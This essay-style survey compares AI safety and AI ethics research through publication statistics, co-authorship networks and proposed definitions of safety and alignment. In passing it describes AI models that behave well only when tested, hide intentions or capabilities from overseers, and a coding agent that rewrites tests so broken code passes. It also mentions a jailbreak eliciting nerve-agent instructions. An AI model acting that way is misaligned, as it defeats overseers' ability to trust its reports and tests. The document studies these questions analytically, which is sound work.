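Alignment researchers also need evidence that most machine learning papers do not provide. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, observes that an ordinary paper shows what a system can do, usually on average. Alignment research has to show what a system will not do, even in the worst case and when someone is trying to provoke it. Most researchers would be pleased with a score of 99.9%, but in alignment the remaining 0.1% matters more because those failures might include a catastrophe.

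An audit has an easier task. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only 1,270 photographs to show that commercial products often failed on darker-skinned women. Ruling out a rare failure takes far more. If a system fails with probability p on each independent test, the chance that n tests find nothing is

(1 − p)^n,

which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A developer who wants 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million ends badly therefore needs about 3 million tests without a failure. Aircraft designers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and nobody could establish that just by flying. Navaie uses the aviation figure as an analogy and not as a target, because nobody has base rates for the failures of advanced AI or a full list of the ways it could fail.

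The arithmetic also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is false if a model recognizes tests and behaves better during them.

This standard separates alignment from ordinary machine learning more clearly than from robustness, because Hendrycks and colleagues had also wanted robustness researchers to prepare for rare, extreme events.

Navaie has begun to check how far alignment papers meet it, but has so far coded only a pilot sample of ten papers, working alone. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine had a substantial discussion of limitations or remaining risks. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four were about red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or robustness, where such tests are the subject.

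Ten papers are too few to settle much, since finding no independent checks among them is compatible with a true rate of up to 27.8% at 95% confidence. Navaie concludes that such checks cannot be common, but a rate above one in four would be respectable in many fields. The pilot also included no ordinary machine learning papers for comparison. A study of at least 30 papers with two coders is under way.

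### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords for safety or ethics, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers. They classified papers with only safety keywords as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and those with both as mixed. They then linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with a single paper.

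By their count, 83.1% of the links stay within one field. For safety researchers alone the figure is 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. An overall rate higher than both of its parts looks like a mistake, but it follows from how the rates treat links between the fields. A network of 1,000 links shows this:

| Link between | Number of links |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 469 |
| Two ethics researchers | 362 |
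| A safety researcher and an ethics researcher | 169 |

The 169 cross-field links count in the denominator of both group rates, which are 469/(469 + 169) = 73.5% and 362/(362 + 169) = 68.2%. They count only once in the overall rate, which is (469 + 362)/1,000 = 83.1%.

Some links would stay within a field even if researchers ignored fields altogether. Each link has two ends, and in this network safety researchers hold about 55% of the ends and ethics researchers 45%. Random pairing would therefore produce

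0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.51,

or 51% of links within a field. The fair comparison is 83% with 51%, not with zero. Put another way, random pairing would give 494 cross-field links in every 1,000, and the real network has 169, about a third as many. Roytburg and Miller also compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels or rewired the links, and the separation was much too large to be an accident.

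These calculations work only if every researcher belongs to one field or the other, but 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network (51.0%) had a record that mixed the two. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated these people in calculating the 83.1%. If they left them out, the figure describes only the more specialized half of the network. If they assigned each person to the field more prominent in their papers, some links counted as within safety connect people who also write about ethics. Either way, the figure makes the fields look more divided than their full membership is.

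An author can easily acquire a mixed record by chance. Of the 6,442 papers, 44.6% counted as safety, 45.9% as ethics and 9.5% as mixed. If authors picked their topics at random in those proportions, 59% of those with two papers would have a mixed record (1 − 0.446² − 0.459²), as would 81% of those with three. The actual share among authors with two or more papers was 51%, so researchers do specialize, but many have worked in both fields.

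Roytburg and Miller found less separation between the fields when they linked papers that shared an author instead of people who shared a paper. The overall rate fell to 71.2%. Only 46.5% of the links from safety papers led to other safety papers, and the rest led to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a small number of authors who publish in both fields.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people, because 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors run through the top 1% of authors. But the figure was still 52.9% with the field labels shuffled at random, so most of this concentration has little to do with which field people belong to. Differences in how many links authors have explain only part of it, since the figure fell to 38.3% when they rewired the links at random but kept each author's number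 of links unchanged.

### Who discusses the other field's ideas

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines what papers do with the other field's ideas, because researchers can collaborate without discussing what divides their fields, or argue in print without collaborating. Its 1,775 ethics papers are all those from the FAccT and AIES conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an existing collection of reviewed papers, extended with preprints and other work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The search ended in July 2025.

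A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions. Integration measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, which gives four combinations:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Number of papers |
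|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

These figures exclude 19 papers whose full text was unavailable. Disengagement makes up 95.4% of the rest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this mode as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields, but their scores don't measure intent. A paper on making image classifiers withstand bad weather, for example, will score low on both scales because fairness is irrelevant to its topic. Although 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers mention the other field at least once, most of these still count as disengaged because a passing citation isn't enough to change the classification.

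Open hostility is rare in these papers, despite the angry exchanges of 2023. Only 32 reject the other field's framing outright, of which 26 are ethics papers and six are safety papers. Some of the ethics papers make the distraction argument, and others object that worries about losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

People from the two fields mostly engage with each other, or clash, over whose values a system should learn, the question Gabriel raised in 2020. Learning from human preferences, which includes RLHF, appears in 25% of the bridging papers and 38% of the confrontational ones, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Moral reasoning shows a similar pattern. About 20% of disengaged papers deal with robustness and resistance to attack, but none of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers do. So alignment has more contact with ethics than robustness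 does, even though most lists put alignment and robustness together under safety.

### What safety and ethics papers contain

The third count, by Silva and Serena Oduro, also comes from *Whose Safety?*. They used a language model to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract, nearly every main-track paper from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Each paper went into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A second, more detailed pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue.

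Their definition of safety is narrow and close to alignment. It covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, along with misuse and catastrophic risk. By this definition, safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the growth came after 2023, when the share was still 1.5%. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, but the conferences also grew fast, so the ethics share stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, when there were 1,213 ethics papers.

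The two groups of papers rely on different evidence. A paper could fall under several headings:

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| The model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Abstract mentions harm to people | 11.3% | 77.8% |

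Studies of people and deployed systems are much more common in ethics than in alignment, but they make up a minority of papers in both fields. Researchers in both fields typically run a model and compute a score. This fits the complaint that fairness research focuses too much on the software and too little on the court or company that uses it.

The last row needs more caution because Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, which almost guarantees a high figure for ethics. They also don't count a mention of catastrophic risk by itself as harm to people, so an abstract that warned only that AI might kill everyone would count as mentioning none. The 11.3% therefore shows that safety papers rarely discuss harm to identifiable people or groups, but it doesn't measure how much their writers care whether people get hurt.

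The share of safety papers that mention harm to people also varies by topic: 2% for interpretability, 17% for alignment training, 22% for red-teaming and 46% for third-party auditing.

Silva and Oduro were most interested in race. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention it, and none names Black communities. This is partly because their rules classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics, as they acknowledge. Two other results depend less on the rules. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, only three use safety vocabulary to describe racial harm, and 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that published just 2.5% of all the papers.

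Even researchers who found that methods for reducing toxic output harm speakers of African American English presented this as an ethics problem, although a safety measure caused the harm. Ethics papers also seldom name Black communities. The model found only 77 of 4,226 that did, but the true number is probably a little higher because it missed some abstracts that referred to these communities only implicitly.

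The count also found very little research on the dangers that dominate public discussion of AI safety. Only 28 papers, or 1.3% of safety research, covered scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or methods for controlling an untrustworthy AI. Silva and Oduro see a gap between what researchers say they fear and what they study. But much of this work appears on company websites, on forums and as preprints, none of which they counted, so their figures understate how much of it exists.

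### Moving robustness and interpretability

Robustness and interpretability could each go in more than one category, and the choice changes the results. Interpretability is the largest topic in Silva and Oduro's safety class, with 761 papers. Together with a little work on monitoring, it made up 32.5% of safety papers in 2025. Without it, safety would have had about 865 papers that year, still well behind ethics. The claim that safety overtook ethics therefore depends on counting interpretability as safety. That is reasonable, because many people in the field study interpretability to find out what a model is pursuing, but an ethicist who wants decisions explained to the people they affect could count some of it as ethics.

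Robustness matters more to Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study, whose safety keywords include "distributional shift", "explainability" and even "testing". Silva and Oduro compared their own labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers that appear in both datasets. They classed 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27.3% of the safety papers as safety, leaving aside those on explainability. They put another 31.0% of these safety papers in the reliability class and 32.1% in general machine learning, for example because "safe" meant cautious in a technical sense unrelated to AI risk.

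So the 83.1% mostly measures how separate ethics is from machine learning safety in the broad sense, of which alignment is a minority. The headcounts support this. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who had published only on safety, about sixteen times the estimated number of full-time technical safety researchers in 2025. Many of the 9,634 will have been students with one paper, but many others probably work on robust or explainable models and would not call themselves part of the alignment community.

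Excluding robustness research would probably lower the measured separation. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data, no paper that engaged seriously with the other field covered robustness, but many covered human values. None of the three teams has published a separate co-authorship figure for alignment and ethics.

### How far people agree with the labels

All three teams used language models to sort papers, because nobody wants to read 69,290 abstracts. They checked the results in different ways:

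| Study | What the model judged | Who checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | Whether a paper is relevant | Two people, on 120 papers | They agreed with the model on 91% and 94% |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Engagement and integration | The researchers, on 272 papers | κ of 0.48 and 0.38, later 0.68 and 0.62 |
| Silva and Oduro | Class, topic, evidence and harm | A second model; one researcher settled 131 disagreements | The researcher sided with the original label in 73% |

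Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects agreement for luck. If two judges agree on a share a of cases and would agree on a share c by chance, then

κ = (a − c)/(1 − c),

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between their two human judges, but that is simply 111 agreements out of 120, with no correction. Since the model kept roughly half of the papers it saw, chance agreement would be about 50%, and the real kappa is probably somewhat above 0.8. That is still good.

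The bigger weakness is that this check covered only whether a paper belonged in the study, while the division into safety and ethics came from counting keywords. In a separate test on 225 papers, the keywords had false positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. Loose keywords could also make some authors who work in one field appear to work in both.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scores require more judgment, and at first they agreed only moderately with the model. Where they disagreed, they read the model's explanation and changed their own score if it convinced them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of the first disagreements may well have been mistakes by the human scorers, but the revised scores are not an independent check on the model because they were made after reading its explanations.

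They examined all 172 papers that the model first placed in the three rare modes, but only 100 of the other 3,364. Even if they had found no mistakes among those 100, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, by the same arithmetic as for rare failures. At that rate, the model would have missed about 100 papers in the rare modes, more than the number of bridging and confrontational papers combined. Disengagement would still account for over 92% of papers, so the main result would hold, but the exact numbers of bridging and confrontational papers are uncertain.

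Silva and Oduro's two models agreed well on which papers to keep (κ = 0.89), fairly well on harm to people (0.70) and less well on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper (0.46). The researcher who settled the disagreements saw only cases where the models differed, so mistakes the models shared went unnoticed. None of this casts doubt on the thirteenfold rise in safety's share of papers, but safety's lead over ethics in 2025 was only 69 papers, small enough for labelling errors to matter.

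### Would other specialities look as separate?

Scientists mostly write with people who study the same thing, and most papers don't discuss most neighbouring subjects. Showing that safety and ethics are unusually far apart would require the same measurements on another pair of specialities, such as privacy and fairness, or computer vision and translation. None of the three teams did this. Roytburg and Miller's comparison with shuffled networks rules out chance as the explanation for the separation, but almost any two specialities would be more separate than expected by chance.

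Their own data give some reason to doubt that this divide is special. They calculated the share of author pairs connected by five or fewer steps from co-author to co-author. It was 23.6% for two safety researchers, 16.9% for a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, and only 15.0% for two ethics researchers. By this measure, a typical ethics researcher is slightly closer to safety researchers than to other ethics researchers. At seven steps, the gap between the fields was no longer statistically significant.

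One likely reason is that ethics is a collection of specialities. Silva and Oduro found that almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, concern privacy, while those at FAccT and AIES are spread across governance, participation and accountability. Someone who proves theorems about protecting medical records and someone who interviews people about police surveillance both count as ethics researchers, but they have no obvious reason to write a paper together.

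## Proposals for where the boundaries should lie, 2025 to 2026

Whether interpretability belongs to safety depends on what people want to use the label for, so counting papers cannot settle the question. Several philosophers and computer scientists have recently argued for particular answers.

### Safety as the reduction of harm

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose the widest definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. This definition includes Gender Shades, as well as research on privacy, the energy used in training, and superintelligence.

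They admit that many people in the field use "AI safety" more narrowly, but they ask what the term should mean. They think a good definition should explain why the field's central projects belong together, and that using it should help reduce the harm AI causes.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare their definition with two rivals, one of which defines the field by its concern with catastrophe. They object that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with extinction. A language model writes hate speech and explains how to make a bomb for the same reason, which is that it learned from text containing both. The catastrophe definition also rewards framing. If two papers report much the same experiment, only the one that adds a claim about future systems counts as safety research under this definition, and the people most likely to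 add that claim already worry about extinction.

The other rival proposal treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and plan how to reduce the risk. This approach fits robustness research but leaves out Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence, Gabriel's question about whose values to use, and proposals to license large training runs.

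Even the harm-based definition of AI safety does not cover all of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude questions of who may legitimately hold power, justice for people AI has already harmed, and work on how AI could help people flourish, such as through new forms of political representation. A rejected job applicant may deserve an explanation even if it prevents no future mistakes. Much of what the ethicist asked about the résumé screener would therefore fall outside AI safety.

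The definition does well on the first criterion, but because it depends on a project's aim, the same interpretability paper would count as AI safety if it were written to prevent harm but not if it were written out of curiosity. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find a similar fault in the catastrophe definition.

Their argument on the second criterion is weaker. They imagine three research communities that rank projects by how much harm each should prevent. One considers all projects, another only those aimed at catastrophes, and the third only engineering. The first community must do at least as well as the others, because its options include all of theirs. Real funders have no such ranking. Suppose one project would keep 1,000 people from being wrongly denied a job interview, and another would slightly reduce the chance of a disaster that kills 8 billion. If the reduction is one in a billion,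 the second project saves 8 lives on average, and if it is one in 10 million, it saves 800. Nobody can estimate such a probability that finely, or say how many lost interviews equal a life. A specialized funder avoids the comparison by choosing an area in advance, which is crude but lets the work start.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the objection that research on catastrophes would lose priority. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and could still be given priority on its merits, though they suspect it would not be. This reply will not reassure someone who thinks the risk of extinction is high.

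### How broad is safety research already?

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) offers some evidence for a broad definition. It argues that tying safety to existential risk excludes researchers who come to it from other directions, misleads the public about what the field does, and leads people who doubt that risk to resist safety measures in general. To find out what safety researchers study, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023, added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones, and kept 383.

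Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety work that engineers have long done on aircraft and medicines.

The search terms partly explain this result. A paper had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so robustness research was certain to feature heavily. The review also left out online forums and most preprints, where people worried about extinction do much of their writing, and it ended before most of the recent growth in safety papers. It still shows that many people work on safety without discussing extinction. It gives less support to merging safety with ethics, since discrimination is not among the eight types.

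### Three ideals called alignment

"Alignment" has no more settled a meaning than "safety". In *Position*, a paper for ICML 2026, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński ask anyone who uses the word to say what they are trying to align, and with what. They find three common answers, and the last column of the table shows how each applies to the invented résumé screener.

| Ideal | What people want to align | With what | How the screener could fail |
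|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions | It misreads a two-column résumé |
| Social judiciousness | A system in use, along with its social setting | An outside moral or social standard | It helps to keep qualified women out of work |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of a future, highly capable system | Goals that would not lead it to seize control | It is not capable enough to fail in this way |

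Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals can conflict, so a change that advances one can set back another. Their main example is hallucination, a language model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact. Reducing it makes a model more reliable and stops it from spreading misinformation, which serves the first two ideals. For takeover avoidance, however, the danger comes from competence. A model with a more accurate picture of the world, including its own situation, might be better at deceiving its overseers or hiding what it can do during a test, so the improvement may be unwelcome unless developers add other protections.

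Whether this happens is unknown, and Jha and colleagues list it as a question for future experiments. The answer probably depends on how developers reduce hallucination. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 70 correctly from what it has learned and 30 by guessing, and five of the guesses are right. Training it to say "I don't know" instead of guessing would remove all 25 false answers without adding to its knowledge of the world, although it would have to distinguish its guesses from its other answers. Connecting it to a reliable database might correct those 25 answers, making it better informed. Fewer falsehoods could also help overseers, who need to be able to trust a model's reports. The worry applies to nearly any gain in ability, so it is an objection to making AI more capable in general.

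A stronger example of theirs involves models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as many do. A developer might penalize such a model whenever its reasoning looks objectionable. The model then appears better behaved, but the training may have taught it to conceal its intentions. This conflict does not depend on the model becoming more capable.

Jha and colleagues conclude from such conflicts that no single ideal can unify the three, but that doesn't follow. Doctors weigh a drug's benefit to the heart against its damage to the kidneys for the sake of one goal, the patient's health. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could likewise say that all three ideals are ways of reducing harm, and that researchers have to weigh them against each other. Task reliability fits less well, since much of it is about making products more useful. Still, using one word for all three makes it harder for people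 to notice the conflicts they need to weigh.

Jha and colleagues also consider the milder objection that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. They accept that some measures, such as filtering training data, could serve both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance with little loss of task reliability, but reply that anyone who claims the ideals are broadly compatible needs to argue for it. The claim that they often conflict also needs an argument, and neither side has data.

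### Stating the standard

Another approach is to worry less about the names of fields and state exactly what a system should conform to. Baum proposes that any claim about alignment specify an aim, such as safety, ethics, legality or the user's intent. The claim would also specify whether what matters is the result, how the system reached it, or both, and whether an individual or a group is the judge.

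To show why the aim needs stating, Baum imagines that philosophers discover the correct moral theory, everybody accepts it, and engineers build it into household robots. The Jones family sends its robot out for groceries, and it doesn't come back, because the theory ranks digging wells for the world's poorest people above shopping for a comfortable family. So even if everyone agreed about morality, what is morally best could still conflict with what the owner asked for.

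Baum then treats alignment as a matter of degree, measured by the share of a system's behaviour that meets a given standard. This works well for small, frequent faults but badly for rare disasters, since an agent that wipes a hospital's records once in a million tasks would score 99.9999%. Baum lets the share required depend on the context.

Two reviews from the summer of 2026 suggest that researchers often leave out such details. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, distinguish the behaviour researchers want, such as less toxic language, from the values, norms or moral judgments that make it desirable. They also ask researchers to state their method and the theory behind their choices. Among 281 papers on language technology, the most common label for the target was "underspecified", followed by safety. The annotators read only titles and abstracts,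 so they would have missed a target explained later in a paper.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment. They report that 79% never defined values, 82% used people's preferences as a substitute, and 91% did not say which people's values they meant. The 82% figure is less surprising given that every paper in the sample cites at least one of four influential works, all of which involve training on human preferences. The 79% figure is uncertain because their readers agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values (kappa 0.22, not far above chance). Still, two teams with different samples made much the same complaint.

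Fuller descriptions would help readers see when two papers on "alignment" have little in common. Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge that such descriptions would not settle which values a system should follow.

### Social harms that add up

All these proposals assume that people can tell a social harm from a catastrophic one. Kasirzadeh (2024) questions this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Most writers imagine an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh adds an "accumulative" kind, in which smaller harms that people usually call ethical or social build up until they pass a critical threshold.

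*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes her scenario, which combines manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each weakens the institutions that might have contained the others, until society collapses and cannot recover. If this is possible, research on surveillance or misinformation is also research on existential risk, and the size of the harm does not separate ethics from safety.

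Others have taken up the idea. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides systemic risk into "decisive" and "accumulative" and counts mass unemployment and the concentration of power as accumulative. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the idea to argue that writers on how humanity might survive AI have considered too few ways a threat could arise. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends it to the daily use of chatbots, but describes its scenario as an illustration, not evidence.

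Jedlička's objection is that every feedback loop in the scenario makes matters worse. Real people notice that their lives are deteriorating, and they protest, organize and pass laws. A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let D be the accumulated damage, h the new damage each year, a the rate at which existing damage breeds more, and b the rate at which people repair it:

next year's D = (1 + a − b) × D + h.

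If D starts at zero, with h = 1 and a = 0.1, it passes 20 in the twelfth year without repair and keeps growing. With b = 0.3, it levels off at 5. A society that collapses at 20 would survive only in the second case, and nobody knows the real values of a and b. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself provoke serious social conflict before any such system exists.

Accumulative risk gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about surveillance and misinformation. It gives them less reason to care about any one biased hiring system, which contributes very little to the collapse of society. The rejected applicants have a complaint whether or not society collapses, so an ethicist might reasonably refuse to base their case on accumulative risk.

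### The case for keeping alignment separate

None of this addresses the best argument for keeping alignment a separate field, which is that it studies a different problem. An auditor who tests a résumé screener can assume that it will not change its behavior to influence the audit. Alignment researchers study systems that might be capable enough to behave well only when someone is checking, as Bostrom warned. Better documentation and more representative test data do not help much against a system that can identify the purpose of a test.

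The problem also requires its own methods. In one branch of the field, scalable oversight, researchers look for ways to supervise a model whose answers the supervisor cannot check. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe how researchers can test such a method today. They choose a subject in which the model performs better than the supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good work out of the model, for instance by having two copies of it debate each other, and the expert then grades the result. A method that works in this test may also work where no human expert exists. Fairness audits have no equivalent, since the auditor usually knows the right answer in advance.

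Only a few hundred people work full-time on technical AI safety of any kind, and Silva and Oduro found hardly any conference papers on scheming or the control of untrustworthy AI. A broad definition of "safety" can hide this shortage. A foundation could double its safety budget from $10 million to $20 million without spending any more on deceptive systems, if the whole increase went to making chatbots more polite. Something similar happened to the word "alignment" after GPT-3, as Krueger complained.

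In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann argues against counting every harmful outcome as misalignment, because nobody could then test whether a system is aligned until the harm occurs. His example is an AI that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its makers would have been delighted, but if transformers later caused a disaster, the AI would count as misaligned under a purely outcome-based definition. Großmann wants people to define the target beforehand, as courts do when they judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time.

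Separation may also suit ethicists. They study legitimacy and justice, which the harm-based definition leaves out and a merged field might neglect. In their later study of the four modes of engagement, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour work on shared problems, but they accept that separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would weaken.

This is a strong case, but for a narrower field than the one people now call alignment. The argument from hidden goals applies to takeover avoidance but not to training a chatbot to follow instructions, which has commercial funding and many researchers, and whose failures users can often see. The case therefore justifies a boundary within alignment research. Researchers working on a distinct problem also don't need separate conferences or exclusive use of the word "safety", just as cardiologists have their own methods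 but still work in general hospitals.

Solving the narrow problem would also leave other problems unsolved. Großmann cites an experiment on models trained to follow the published principles of Anthropic's Claude. Groups of them working together achieved business goals more effectively than single models, but met the ethical criteria less well. The experiment shows that testing models one at a time is not enough. It does not prove that individually aligned models can behave badly as a group, because it did not establish that each model was perfectly aligned on its own. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that the alignment of interacting agents will depend partly on the institutions that govern them, and economists and lawyers know more about institutions than most alignment researchers do.

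### Three cases

Three example failures make the proposals easier to compare. In the first, a jailbreak, a user words a request to get past a chatbot's safeguards, and the chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent. In the second, hiring software ranks women below equally qualified men. In the third, a coding agent told to repair a program rewrites the program's tests so that the broken code passes. The verdicts in the table follow from each proposal's definitions, though the proposals do not discuss these exact cases.

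| Proposal | Jailbreak | Biased ranking | Rewritten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-based definition | AI safety | AI safety | AI safety, if the research aims to prevent harm and not just to improve a product |
| Three ideals | Social judiciousness, as malicious use; also task reliability, since the developer wanted a refusal | Social judiciousness; also task reliability, if the employer wanted the best candidates | Task reliability; also takeover avoidance, if the agent has learned a wrong goal |
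| Baum's taxonomy | A failure of security, because a hostile outsider caused it | A failure of safety if nobody intended it; unethical in either case | A failure to follow the user's intent |
| Separate field of intent alignment | Mostly outside: the model was tricked | Mostly outside, unless the software is pursuing a goal of its own | Inside |

The rewritten tests are the only case that clearly belongs to a separate field of alignment. How the jailbreak is classified depends on whose intentions count, since the chatbot did what its user wanted but not what its developer wanted. The classification of the biased ranking changes most from row to row. For Baum, it depends on whether the employer intended the discrimination, because software designed to discriminate is working as designed and is therefore "safe".

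Under the harm-based definition, work on all three cases would compete for the same funding. A fund for alignment alone would support work on the rewritten tests and probably nothing on the ranking. That is reasonable if somebody else pays for research on hiring, but a government that sets up the narrow fund should check that somebody does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would also have funders accept proposals that never mention catastrophe. This has little downside and would end the habit of adding a paragraph about superintelligence to proposals for ordinary experiments.

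Jha and colleagues have a stronger argument on peer review, where they want large conferences to have separate tracks and reviewers for the different kinds of alignment. The three cases need different evidence, and few reviewers can judge all of it. A study of the ranking has to compare suitable groups, a study of jailbreaks has to allow for attackers who change their methods, and a study of the coding agent has to rule out mere confusion as the cause of its behavior. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same venues, but the two proposals are compatible, because one conference can assign different reviewers to different papers. Some papers need more than one kind of reviewer. For example, a reviewer who knows only about safeguards might approve of one that blocks toxic language but also silences speakers of African American English.

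The labels are riskier in legislation, because a company can choose whichever reading is easiest to satisfy. Jha and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing between the ideals, so an auditor might test whether a model can copy itself when the concern is demographic bias, or the reverse. If an employer wanted to hire only men, a system that ranked every woman last could pass an audit of intent, and the coding agent could pass an audit of fairness as long as it rewrote everyone's tests equally. A rule would catch both failures if it specified each one and the evidence a company must produce to rule it out.
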